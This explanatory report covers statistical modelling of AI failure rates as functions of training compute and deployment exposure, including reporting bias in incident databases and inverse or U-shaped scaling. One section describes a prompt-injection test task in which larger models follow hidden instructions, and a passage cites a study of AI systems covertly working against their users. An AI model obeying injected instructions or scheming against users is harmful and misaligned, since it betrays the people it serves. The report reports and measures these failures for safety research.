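# Modelling how AI failure rates change with training compute and deployment exposure

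## Failure rates, exposure and what nonlinear means

The failure rate of an AI system is the expected number of failures per unit of use, for example crashes per million miles for a self-driving car or harmful answers per million queries for a chatbot. It depends partly on how developers built the system and partly on who uses it, how much and for how long. Among the development factors, this report focuses mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Reliability engineers estimate similar relationships for machines and conventional software, and most of the vocabulary comes from their field.

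A developer usually has test results for a handful of models and some months of records from those already in use. The developer wants to use these to estimate the failure rate of the next, larger model, or of the present model once ten times as many people have it. This can mean extrapolating far beyond the data. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets for language models (the systems behind chatbots) typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in service process billions a day. Extrapolating that far requires assuming a curve, and much of the estimate then depends on the curve's shape.

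### The terms

The examples in this table concern an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code or editing files.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | An event of a stated kind that counts against the system | The agent deletes a file that its user told it to keep |
| Exposure | The amount of opportunity to fail, in a stated unit | 60,000 agent runs in a month |
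| Failure rate | Expected failures per unit of exposure | 0.2 such deletions per 1,000 runs |
| Hazard | The failure rate at a given moment of a process, given that it has not yet failed | The rate of deletions per hour among runs that have reached their third hour without one |
| Cumulative hazard | The hazard added up from the start to a given moment | 0.1 per hour over five hours comes to 0.5 |
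| Covariate | A measured quantity that the failure rate may depend on | Training compute, or months since release |

Calendar time is often a poor unit of exposure for AI. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) suggests measuring exposure by the number of calls for an algorithm and miles driven for a vehicle. For agents, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) proposes task-hours or tool calls.

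Their figures for self-driving cars on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019 show why event counts should be divided by exposure, here miles driven. The event is a disengagement, an exit from autonomous mode. Waymo had the most disengagements of the four companies in the data, 224, so a ranking by raw counts would put it last, but it had the lowest rate, 0.083 per 1,000 miles. Zoox had 58 disengagements, at 0.593 per 1,000 miles, about seven times Waymo's rate. Those rates imply that Waymo drove roughly 2.7 million miles and Zoox under 100,000.

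A hazard is a rate with a condition attached. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it through the probability that an item fails in a short interval after time t, given no failure up to t. Dividing that probability by the length of the interval, and letting the length shrink to zero, gives the hazard λ(t). Write S(t) for the probability of reaching t without a failure. The hazard is then the rate at which log S(t) falls, and since S(0) = 1, adding up the hazard gives

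S(t) = exp(−Λ(t)),

where Λ(t) is the cumulative hazard, as Rodríguez (2018) derives in *Survival Analysis*.

An agent with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour has a cumulative hazard Λ of 0.5 over a five-hour task, and it finishes without a failure about 61% of the time. A second agent has a hazard of 0.3 in the first hour and 0.05 in each of the other four, so its Λ is also 0.5 and it finishes just as often. But the second agent fails in the first hour 26% of the time, compared with 10% for the first agent. A developer who tested both for one hour would badly misjudge how they compare over five.

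Electropedia's definition covers items that fail once and stay failed, but most AI systems keep running after a bad answer or a disengagement. For these systems, Hong and colleagues use an event intensity, which is the expected number of failures per unit of time at time t, whether or not the system has failed before. Adding up the intensity over time gives the expected number of failures to date. In their test-vehicle example, a car's intensity is its daily mileage multiplied by a baseline rate per 1,000 miles, and the baseline may change over the two years.

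### The basic count model

Let N be the exposure, r the failure rate and x the covariates. The basic model is

expected failures = N × r(x), with log r(x) = f(x).

Taking logarithms of the first equation gives log(expected failures) = log N + f(x). The term log N is the offset. Its coefficient is fixed at 1, so expected failures are proportional to exposure, and doubling the miles doubles the expected failures if x stays the same. Most of the modelling work is choosing f, which describes how the failure rate changes with x.

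In the simplest case f is a straight line, a + bx, and each one-unit increase in x multiplies the rate by e^b. If x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, that factor applies to every tenfold increase in compute. Pan and colleagues fit such a line to each company's disengagements, with x as the calendar month. For Cruise they find b = −0.072, so the rate per mile fell about 7% a month, which would be 58% over a year. For Waymo b is −0.021 with a standard error of 0.016, too close to zero to count as improvement. Hong and colleagues had analysed records from the same two years vehicle by vehicle and listed Waymo among the companies whose rate was falling. Even the direction of a trend can depend on how the analyst groups the data and allows for scatter.

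The equation above gives only the expected count, and actual counts vary around it. The usual starting point is the Poisson distribution, under which the probability of exactly k failures when μ are expected is e^(−μ) μ^k / k!. Its variance equals its mean. If four failures are expected, a developer will see none about 2% of the time and eight or more about 5% of the time, even if the system has not changed.

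Some exposure consists of separate trials that each pass or fail, such as test questions or agent runs with a pass mark. If n such trials are independent and have the same failure probability p, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. The Poisson version suits exposure with no natural limit on failures, such as miles driven, since a car can disengage several times in one mile. The two nearly coincide when n is very large and p is very small, with μ = np. University of Chicago's *Generalized Linear Models For Count Data* compares them in a less extreme case, with 50 trials and p = 0.03, where the chance of no failure is still similar, at 21.8% under the binomial and 22.3% under the Poisson.

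Modelling the logarithm of the rate ensures that no choice of f can produce a negative rate, because a logarithm can take any value but always corresponds to a positive rate. Suppose a model trained with 10²³ FLOP fails 10 times per 1,000 queries and one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP fails 4 times. A straight line through the raw rates gives −2 failures per 1,000 at 10²⁵ FLOP, which is impossible, while a straight line through their logarithms gives 1.6. Using the logarithm is still an assumption about the world. The untransformed mean and its square root are alternatives for count data, and the choice determines how the mean varies with the covariates, according to lecture slides from the University of Oxford.

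Probabilities also have a ceiling. Doubling a 60% failure probability would give 120%, so binomial models use the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), in place of log p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = f(x).

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026) uses the log-odds scale to measure how changes in a test environment affect the chance that a language model takes an action its users did not sanction. It argues that a move from 1% to 5% is a far bigger change than one from 50% to 54%, though both are four percentage points. Going from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% or from 96% to 98% roughly doubles the odds, so all three are changes of about the same size on the log-odds scale. When failures are rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so log-odds and log rate give practically the same answer, but they start to differ as failures become common.

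The same form appears in work on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) models the probability of a right answer as an S-shaped logistic function of the logarithm of model scale, with an allowance for lucky guesses. The allowance also matters for failure rates, because a model that guesses at random on four-option questions fails 75% of the time. A curve that rises to 100% for the weakest models will therefore have the wrong shape at that end.

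### Three things called nonlinear

People mean different things when they call AI failures nonlinear, and one of these meanings involves no change in the AI system or in how people use it.

If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The values below are for p = 1 in 100,000.

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
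|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | nearly 100% |

The expected number of failures grows in proportion to use. The chance of at least one failure grows almost in proportion at first, then more slowly, because it cannot exceed 100%. A developer who runs 10,000 tests on this system has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, but will almost certainly see some within the first million uses after release, even though the system has not changed. Jones and colleagues give the formula for the realistic case in which queries differ. If query i has elicitation probability pᵢ (the chance that the model produces the unwanted behaviour when it answers the query once), the chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

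These formulas depend heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose failures instead arrive in bursts of ten, perhaps because one user finds a trick and repeats it, while the average stays at 1 per 100,000 uses. The first 100,000 uses then contain an average of 0.1 bursts, and the chance of at least one failure drops from 63% to about 10%.

"Nonlinear" can also mean that failures are not proportional to use. For example, if monthly sessions double from one million to two million, 20 failures would become 40 under proportionality. If there are 50 instead, and the difference is more than chance, then something about the use has changed as well as its volume. Later users may make different requests from early users, or popularity may attract people who try to break the system. The offset in the basic model forces expected failures to be proportional to exposure. To allow for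 other patterns, an analyst can raise exposure to a power other than 1, called the exposure exponent.

The remaining meaning is that the rate itself curves or changes direction as compute or time increases, at a given volume of use. This is mathematically possible because a hazard has to be non-negative but need not steadily rise or fall, according to lecture slides from the University of Warwick, where one of the plotted shapes is the "bathtub". IEEE's *Failure Rate* explains that the bathtub occurs in hardware because the rate falls early on as units with manufacturing defects fail and drop out, stays roughly level for a while, and climbs again as the remaining units wear out. A trained model does not wear out physically, but Hong and colleagues observe that an AI model can perform worse over time in the field because conditions around it change.

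They also propose writing the rate so that it separates the system from its surroundings. For each type of troublesome event, such as an unfamiliar object or an attack, they multiply the rate at which the event arrives by the probability that it leads to a failure, then add up the types. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a chatbot's queries is a disguised harmful request, and the chatbot complies with 1 in 50 of those. Its failure rate is 20 per million queries. If a better model complies with only 1 in 100, but disguised requests have tripled by then, the failure rate rises to 30 per million.

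A relationship can be straight on one set of axes and curved on another. A rate that halves with every tenfold increase in compute is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and a curve that flattens towards zero when neither is. But a rate that falls and then rises will do so on linear, logarithmic and log-odds scales, because the logarithm and the log-odds both increase whenever the underlying number does.

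Missing a turn in the trend is also the more serious mistake. Suppose five models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, have true failure rates of 16, 8, 4, 8 and 16 per 1,000 queries. A developer who has built the first three and fits a straight line to the logarithms of their rates will forecast 2 for the fourth and 1 for the fifth. These forecasts are too low by factors of 4 and 16, and they show the failure rate falling when it is actually rising. A straight line fitted to all five models is flat, at about 9 per 1,000, which wrongly suggests that compute makes no difference. The numbers are invented, but some measured results do follow a U shape as models grow.

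An analyst therefore first defines what counts as a failure and how to measure exposure, then looks for the shape of the relationship, then chooses and fits a curve that can take that shape, and finally forecasts beyond the data. How far the forecast can extend depends on how many failures and models the curve is based on, and on whether the system and its use stayed the same while failures were being counted.

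## Defining the failure and measuring exposure

The failures and the exposure in a failure rate have to cover the same systems, people and dates. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for writing the question down before anyone starts counting. The format, called SORT for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe, produces questions of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The paper's main example concerns chatbots and self-harm.

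| Part | What it fixes | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and conversational AI systems |
| Opportunity | What exposes them to the risk | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The event to count | The system encourages suicide or self-harm, or fails to discourage it |
| Timeframe | The period | A calendar year |

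The subject and opportunity together define the exposure, and the risk event is the failure. Mengesha and colleagues call the number of risk events "harm", but in this example it counts bad responses, whether or not anyone was hurt.

If the question leaves out the opportunity, the denominator includes every chatbot conversation, and the rate falls whenever more people use chatbots for homework. A question can also be too narrow. If it covers only teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, most of the records an analyst finds will match only partly, because they concern adults or people who survived. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the question may need broadening.

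### Grading the evidence

The analyst grades the evidence for failures and for exposure separately, in four tiers. At tier 1, an authoritative source gives the number directly, as mandatory crash filings do. At tier 2, the analyst builds an estimate from several partial sources. At tier 3, there is too little data for that, so experts give a plausible range. At tier 4, the analyst abstains because the experts cannot agree or because the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom. A range of 50 to 8,000 failures, for example, is too wide to use. The weaker of the two grades sets the confidence in the result.

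No source counts the conversations in the chatbot question, so Mengesha and colleagues work at tier 2. They estimate that the number of Americans using chatbots each week rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI reports that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to users of all chatbots gives roughly 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They multiply these totals by the share of responses that were undesired. Based on OpenAI's figures, they put that share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives about 2.4 million failures in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

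Failures therefore rose by two-thirds, while the failure rate fell from 60% of relevant conversations to about 33%. The relative fall is easier to defend than either percentage. OpenAI measured its response figures on "challenging" conversations, so 60% probably overstates the failure rate in ordinary ones. If the figures overstate failure by the same factor for every model, the ratio between the two years is unaffected. But the estimated fall also assumes that other companies' chatbots improved on the same dates as ChatGPT, whose share of users dropped from around 80% to around 60% over the two years.

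### Why counts of reports mislead

Most public data on AI failures consists of reports, and many failures never become reports. The expected number in the record is

recorded failures = failure rate × exposure × reporting probability,

where the reporting probability is the chance that a failure ends up in the record. In the invented example below, the number of reports triples while the failure rate falls.

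| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 million | 30 million |
| True failures per million sessions | 50 | 40 |
| True failures | 500 | 1,200 |
| Reporting probability | 4% | 5% |
| Reports | 20 | 60 |
| Reports per million sessions | 2 | 2 |

Dividing by exposure removes the false increase but still misses the improvement, because the failure rate fell by a fifth while the reporting probability rose by a quarter, and the two changes cancel exactly. In the basic count model, the logarithm of the reporting probability is added to f(x), so a trend in reporting looks the same as a trend in failures, no matter how many reports of the same kind are collected.

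The reporting probability can change a lot because a failure has to pass several steps before it enters a database. Mengesha and colleagues list six: someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and disclose it, and the report must then be picked up by a database and fall within its scope. If half of the cases that reach each step pass it, 1.6% enter the database. If 55% pass each step, 2.8% enter, and reports grow by 77% with no change in the number of failures.

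The direction of the bias is often unclear. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of incidents for insurers, describes two opposing effects. Public attention to AI increases reporting while use is also growing, but individual incidents attract less coverage once AI becomes routine. It suggests that under-reporting probably dominates. News-based databases also over-represent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), and favour sudden, alarming events over harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026). *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected posts on X about AI systems that appeared to work covertly against their users' wishes. It concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, and that only developers' internal monitoring could show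 by how much.

Databases can also overcount cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, for their chatbot question and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

### Checking a database against mandatory reports

Self-driving cars are a rare case where public reports can be compared with a fuller record. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the collision reports with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of mainly news articles that contributors submit. The paper finds 75 self-driving incidents in the database between July 2014 and February 2025. In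 its monthly comparison, which starts in January 2019, the database has at most 4 incidents a month, while the state's record has up to 22 collisions.

The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 would mean they rise and fall in perfect proportion. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to at most 0.199, so slow news coverage does not explain the mismatch. Treating the months as independent gives a 95% interval of about −0.11 to 0.34, which rules out a strong correlation.

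Some of the mismatch would appear even in an unbiased database. Suppose collisions average 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and a database records 8% of them at random. Its monthly counts would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the full record, because most of the variation in a count that averages less than one a month is due to chance.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months of each series into six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to the level and recent trend of the counts. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa rescales agreement so that chance scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, and here it is

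(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

The phase definitions cause part of this low score. The database had no incidents in 46 months, so those months fall in the phase called "no evidenced occurrence". The state's record is never in that phase, so the two sources could not agree in those months. The paper counts 85 months, although January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74. By the paper's count, the sources could have agreed in the other 39 months. They agreed in 13, compared with about 8 expected by chance. That agreement is still weak, but the database is slightly more informative than a kappa of 0.062 suggests.

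The timing of shifts differed too. Abraham and colleagues ran the same algorithm on both series to find changepoints, dates when the average level shifts. It found five in the state's record and three in the database, and only February 2021 and November 2024 appeared in both. After Cruise suspended its cars in October 2023, its collisions in the state's record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The database has slightly more incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute this increase to media coverage, though it is not statistically significant.

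They argue that experts can get more out of the database by reading the reports themselves. From the text and location of incidents, they identified when Waymo started driving in California, as well as Cruise's arrival in 2022 and withdrawal in 2023. However, they already knew the industry's history, so this was not a blind test.

For December 2020 to November 2024, Abraham and colleagues could also divide the number of incidents by mileage. The database had 39 incidents and companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly count was roughly flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. They take this to suggest that growth in driving, rather than growing risk, accounts for the number of incidents.

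The p-value for that fall is 0.274, meaning that if the rate had no trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. Working back from the p-value gives a 95% interval for the slope of about −0.065 to +0.019. The estimated slope implies that the rate halved over the four years, but the top of the interval implies that it rose by about 70%. So the data are compatible with their reading but don't show that safety held steady. The rate also divides incidents from several states by miles from California alone, so expansion into other states would push it up even if the cars were no less safe.

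Mandatory crash reports for the whole country give a clearer result, partly because there are many more of them. Mengesha and colleagues used reports to the federal road-safety regulator, 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and estimated that autonomous mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. The rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 reports per million miles. The mileage is the weak part of this estimate. They scaled it up from Waymo's own figures, using the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using 49% alone gives a 2025 rate of about 4.4, and 68% alone gives about 7.5, so the rate falls in either case.

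### Choosing the unit of exposure

Most AI products have several possible units of exposure, and the failure rate can fall when measured in one unit but rise in another. The figures below are for an invented agent whose users start giving it longer tasks. It fails 200 times in the first quarter and 360 times in the second. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

| Unit | Exposure, first quarter | Exposure, second quarter | Failure rate | Change |
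|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 120,000 | 2 to 3 per 1,000 | +50% |
| Agent runs | 1 million | 1.5 million | 0.20 to 0.24 per 1,000 | +20% |
| Queries | 4 million | 7.2 million | 50 to 50 per million | None |
| Hours | 100,000 | 300,000 | 2 to 1.2 per 1,000 | −40% |
| Tokens | 20 billion | 80 billion | 10 to 4.5 per billion | −55% |

All five rates are correct. The rate per run rose even as the rate per hour fell because the average run doubled in length, from 6 to 12 minutes, and failures per run equal failures per hour multiplied by hours per run. Someone deciding whether to start a run needs the rate per run, while a manager planning supervision for each hour of operation needs the rate per hour.

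The best unit of exposure for judging the system itself is usually the one closest to the opportunity to fail. If the failure is deleting a file the user wanted to keep, that unit might be a command that changes files. Tokens are often a poor choice because a model that writes longer answers will have a lower failure rate per token without failing any less often. Forecasting also requires a unit whose future volume the developer can predict.

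Medicine has the same difficulty. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) compares three denominators for patient harm: every output of the AI system, every clinical decision it assists, and every patient encounter in which it is active. Suppose one patient is harmed in 100 hospital stays, and each stay involves 300 outputs and 5 assisted decisions. The rate is then 1 in 100 stays, 1 in 500 decisions or 1 in 30,000 outputs. If the hospital adds a monitoring tool that doubles the outputs without affecting patients, the rate per output halves.

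A denominator that is easy to find may also be a poor measure of exposure if it hardly changes. Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know whether scams using AI-generated video, images or voices were becoming more effective. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. The number of American adults who use the internet has been stable at about 249 million, so complaints per internet user also rose by about half. Attempted scams would be a better denominator, and they may have grown faster than complaints, in which case the success rate per attempt fell. Nobody has a reliable count of attempts, so Mengesha and colleagues leave the question unclassified.

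A company can make a similar mistake with its own records. A bank that uses AI on a tenth of its loans but divides AI errors by all its loans will report a tenth of the true rate. If it then extends the AI to every loan, its reported rate will rise tenfold even though the system has not changed. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, requires every rate to be stated with its exposure unit and separates total business activity from decisions that the AI influenced.

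### Late and missing reports

Recent months often look safer than they were because some incidents have not been reported yet. In the self-driving data from the AI Incident Database, the average delay between an incident and its report was 170 days. An analyst can use past records to estimate the fraction of incidents usually reported within a given time, then divide recent counts by that fraction. If 60% are usually reported within a month, three recorded incidents from last month become an estimated five. This method assumes that current reporting delays are similar to past ones.

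The choice of date can also reverse a trend. Abraham and colleagues found that the self-driving series rose over time when they dated events by when they happened, but fell when they dated them by when they were reported.

Correcting for delay cannot recover failures that nobody reports. If the records are real and distinct, their number is a lower bound on failures. To calculate an upper bound, we need another source for the lowest plausible probability that a failure is reported. For consumer fraud, surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that about 4.8% of victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a business-complaints organisation. Mengesha and colleagues therefore multiply complaints about one type of cryptocurrency scam by roughly 20, and estimate about 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025.

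Multiplying both years' counts by 20 doesn't change the trend, so the survey only helps estimate the level. A more useful check on the trend is how much reporting would have to change to explain it. Complaints about this scam rose from about 42,000 to 62,000. If the share of victims who complain had risen from 4.8% to 7.1%, that would account for the whole increase.

Two separate lists of failures can also help estimate how many are missing from both. Epidemiologists use this method, called capture-recapture, for incomplete disease records. Suppose one list has 40 incidents and another has 30, with 12 on both. The second list contains 12 of the first list's 40, or 30%, which suggests that it contains about 30% of all incidents and that the total is about 100. The method assumes that appearing on one list makes an incident no more likely to appear on the other. News-based databases probably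 share many sources, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

Mengesha and colleagues simulate the remaining uncertainty. They give each estimate an uncertainty factor u, meaning the true value has a 95% chance of lying between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. They then draw failures and exposure for both years from log-normal distributions, whose logarithms follow a bell curve with standard deviation ln(u)/1.96. Each draw gives one possible change in the failure rate, and many draws show how much the change could vary.

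For the chatbot question, the paper uses a factor of 2 for failures and 1.5 for exposure. With those factors, the 2025 rate could be anywhere from about 0.18 to 1.7 times the 2024 rate, and the chance that it fell by more than about 5% is around 82%. The paper's own figure for "mitigating", its label for rising exposure with a falling rate, is only 58.6% because its method shifts weight to "unclassifiable" when the draws differ in direction.

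The simulation also draws failures and exposure independently, even though they calculated failures by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses. An error in exposure therefore affects both numbers and cancels out of the rate. If the factor of 2 for failures already includes the factor of 1.5 for exposure, accounting for the shared error raises the chance of a fall from about 82% to 91%. Both percentages depend on factors that they estimated only roughly.

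Where no bound is possible, Srivastava's rule is to abstain explicitly and never to record the missing risk as zero.

### Failure, harm and severity

A failure may harm nobody, and some harms are much worse than others. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate these by writing

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × average severity of harm.

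The middle term depends on what happens after the failure, including whether a person or another program catches it in time. Suppose an agent approves a wrong refund in 1 of every 1,000 runs, reviewers miss 10% of these, and each one they miss costs $500. The expected loss is 5 cents per run. A new model makes half as many mistakes, so the company cuts back on reviewing, and reviewers now miss 40% of them. The expected loss doubles to 10 cents per run.

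Srivastava and Sah assume that harm always begins with a failure and that the amount of automation does not change how often the system fails. Srivastava's later *R-BED* drops both assumptions. It treats misuse and intended behaviour as separate pathways to harm, since a system can do what its developer specified and still hurt someone.

The split also shows why losses are a poor guide to failure rates. Srivastava and Sah apply their formula to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after deploying faulty software. They assume a maximum loss of $500 million and a 0.9 chance of harm given failure, then calculate a failure probability of about 0.98 from the actual loss. A single disaster cannot support that estimate, because the calculation starts from a case in which the software failed and leaves out the deployments that went well.

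Unlike test results, which mostly record failures, incident databases mostly record harm. For the chatbot question, the AI Incident Database had two matching cases in 2024, both suicides, against an estimated 2.4 million bad responses. The ratio, less than one in a million, combines the chance that a bad response leads to a death with the reporting probability, so it doesn't measure either one separately.

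Weighting incidents by severity does not necessarily solve the problem. Abraham and colleagues gave each self-driving incident a weight of 1, 3, 10 or 50. The weighted series rose slightly (p = 0.078), while the plain count was flat. But the weights were based on ratings of national-security impact, and none of the known fatal crashes received the top rating. Three of the 75 incidents had a weight of 10, and the rest had 1 or 3. To find out whether fatal crashes are becoming more common, an analyst has to count them as a separate kind of failure with their own rate.

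## What shapes have been found as models grow

Most of the evidence on how failure rates change with model size comes from test questions, where a wrong answer is the failure and each question is one unit of exposure. Larger models usually fail less often, but on some tasks they fail more often, and on others the trend changes direction as models grow.

Researchers name these shapes after accuracy, so the failure rate has the opposite shape to the one in the name.

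| Name | Accuracy as models grow | Failure rate as models grow |
|---|---|---|
| Standard or positive scaling | Rises | Falls |
| Inverse scaling | Falls | Rises |
| U-shaped scaling | Falls, then rises | Rises, then falls |
| Inverted-U scaling | Rises, then falls | Falls, then rises |

The earlier example of five models, in which a forecast from the first three missed the later rise in failures, showed inverted-U scaling.

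### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest in 2022 for tasks on which larger language models do worse. The contest received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes. It awarded no first or second prizes, partly because many tasks did not show that the failure would matter in the real world. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and their training compute ranged from about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Human checkers agreed with at least 98% of the answer key on every winning task, so wrong keys do not explain the results.

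The organisers propose four causes.

| Proposed cause | Example task | How larger models go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides instructions | Memo Trap: end a famous saying with a different word | They give the usual ending |
| Imitation of human mistakes | Modus Tollens: judge a valid argument that people often misjudge | They reject the argument |
| An easier "distractor" task | NeQA: say what a beagle is *not* | They ignore the "not" and answer "dog" |
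| Misleading examples in the prompt | Hindsight Neglect: judge whether a bet was wise | They judge by whether the bet paid off |

On NeQA, small models guessed at random, and many model series fell below chance at around 10²² FLOP. Accuracy fell further on Modus Tollens, from nearly 100% to nearly 0%. But the right answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so a model that comes to prefer "No" for this kind of prompt will get them all wrong. The size of that drop is therefore a poor measure of how much worse the model's logic became.

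### When the trend turned

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the same 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about five times as much as any model in the contest. In the final version of the paper, performance on six tasks is U-shaped, falling and then rising as models grow. It keeps falling on four tasks and improves throughout on one. The first version used altered prompts, so its counts are not comparable.

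Accuracy can follow a U shape without recovering fully. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six tasks, including NeQA and Memo Trap, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. The shapes are also based on only four PaLM models. If scale made no difference and the four accuracies came out in random order, they would form a U a quarter of the time and an inverted U another quarter. NeQA has 300 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and a slight upturn there could be noise.

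Wei and colleagues suggest that distractor tasks cause the turn. Suppose a question has two options, and the distractor leads to the wrong one. Let d be the probability that a model does the distractor task and t the probability that it does the true task. If it does neither, it guesses. Then

failure rate = d + (1 − d − t)/2 = 1/2 + (d − t)/2.

A small model that can do neither task fails 50% of the time. A medium one with d = 0.6 and t = 0.1 fails 75% of the time, and a large one with d = 0.1 and t = 0.8 fails 15% of the time. The failure rate rises while d grows faster than t, and falls once t grows faster. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it. The explanation fits tasks with distractors or misleading examples better than tasks where the model repeats memorised text, since more training could strengthen both the memory and the ability to override it.

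### Prompt injection

One of the contest tasks, which tested prompt injection, had the inverted-U shape. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that a model has to process. The task tells a model to repeat or capitalise sentences and not to follow any instructions inside them. The last sentence contains an instruction, such as a request to list the seven dwarves, and the right response starts by copying that sentence.

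The score is the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right text. McKenzie and colleagues found that in every model series, loss fell until training compute reached around 10²¹ FLOP and then rose, so a developer who stopped at that point would have seen only improvement. They suggest that the smallest models cannot copy the text, medium ones can, and larger ones start to follow the hidden instruction.

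For PaLM, Wei and colleagues list the same task as plain inverse scaling. The spacing of the models may explain the difference. The smallest PaLM model used about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The next had 8 billion parameters and used about 4 × 10²² FLOP, estimated by scaling down from the largest model in proportion to size. No PaLM model was therefore near the point where the other series turned.

Loss can also rise without failures becoming more common. Suppose a model must choose between two words in each of two sentences, and its answer is the word it gives the higher probability. A larger model raises the probability of the right word from 45% to 55% in one sentence but lowers it from 40% to 1% in the other. Failures drop from two to one, but the average loss rises from 0.86 to 2.60 because the larger model is very confident in its remaining mistake. To estimate how often models obey hidden instructions,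 a developer would therefore need to count the times they do instead of relying on loss.

### Model size and training data

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens of training text, so two models with the same compute can differ a lot in size and amount of training text. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) separate these two factors using Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested each model at eight points during training, on ten of the contest tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA, which checks whether models prefer facts to popular misconceptions.

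On 5 of the 12 tasks, accuracy clearly fell as training went on, and fell more in larger models. On 3 others, only the largest one or two models showed signs of a fall. The 6.9-billion-parameter model after 128 billion tokens and the 2.8-billion-parameter model after 300 billion have each used about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a plot against compute puts them at about the same point on the horizontal axis, even if their failure rates differ.

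One of the results also shows that a straight-line fit can miss a change in direction. On a task called Resisting Correction, models have to repeat a sentence without fixing its errors. Michaelov and Bergen's regression found that accuracy rose with both parameters and tokens (p < 0.001 for each), but the largest model, which had been among the best at this task, got worse late in training.

### How often the trend is regular

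The contest was for tasks on which larger models do worse, so its results can't show how common such tasks are. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined 46 established tasks from an earlier scaling study by Gadre and colleagues. They plotted task performance against validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it was not trained on. Performance improved predictably on 18 tasks (39%), meaning that the plot was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss.

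The other 28 tasks (61%) fall into five categories: inverse (performance gets worse), nonmonotonic (it changes direction), noisy (it improves with a lot of scatter), trendless, and breakthrough (it stays flat and then improves sharply). Larger models do worse on only some of these tasks, so the 61% figure overstates how often scale hurts performance. The 46 tasks are also not a random sample of what people use AI for.

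The choice of validation text changes each model's measured loss, and therefore its horizontal position on the plot. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, models trained on two different collections of web text followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on general web text, but separate curves when they measured it on computer code. On another task, the same change reversed which training collection looked better. A single curve drawn through both groups of models could then have a bend that neither group has.

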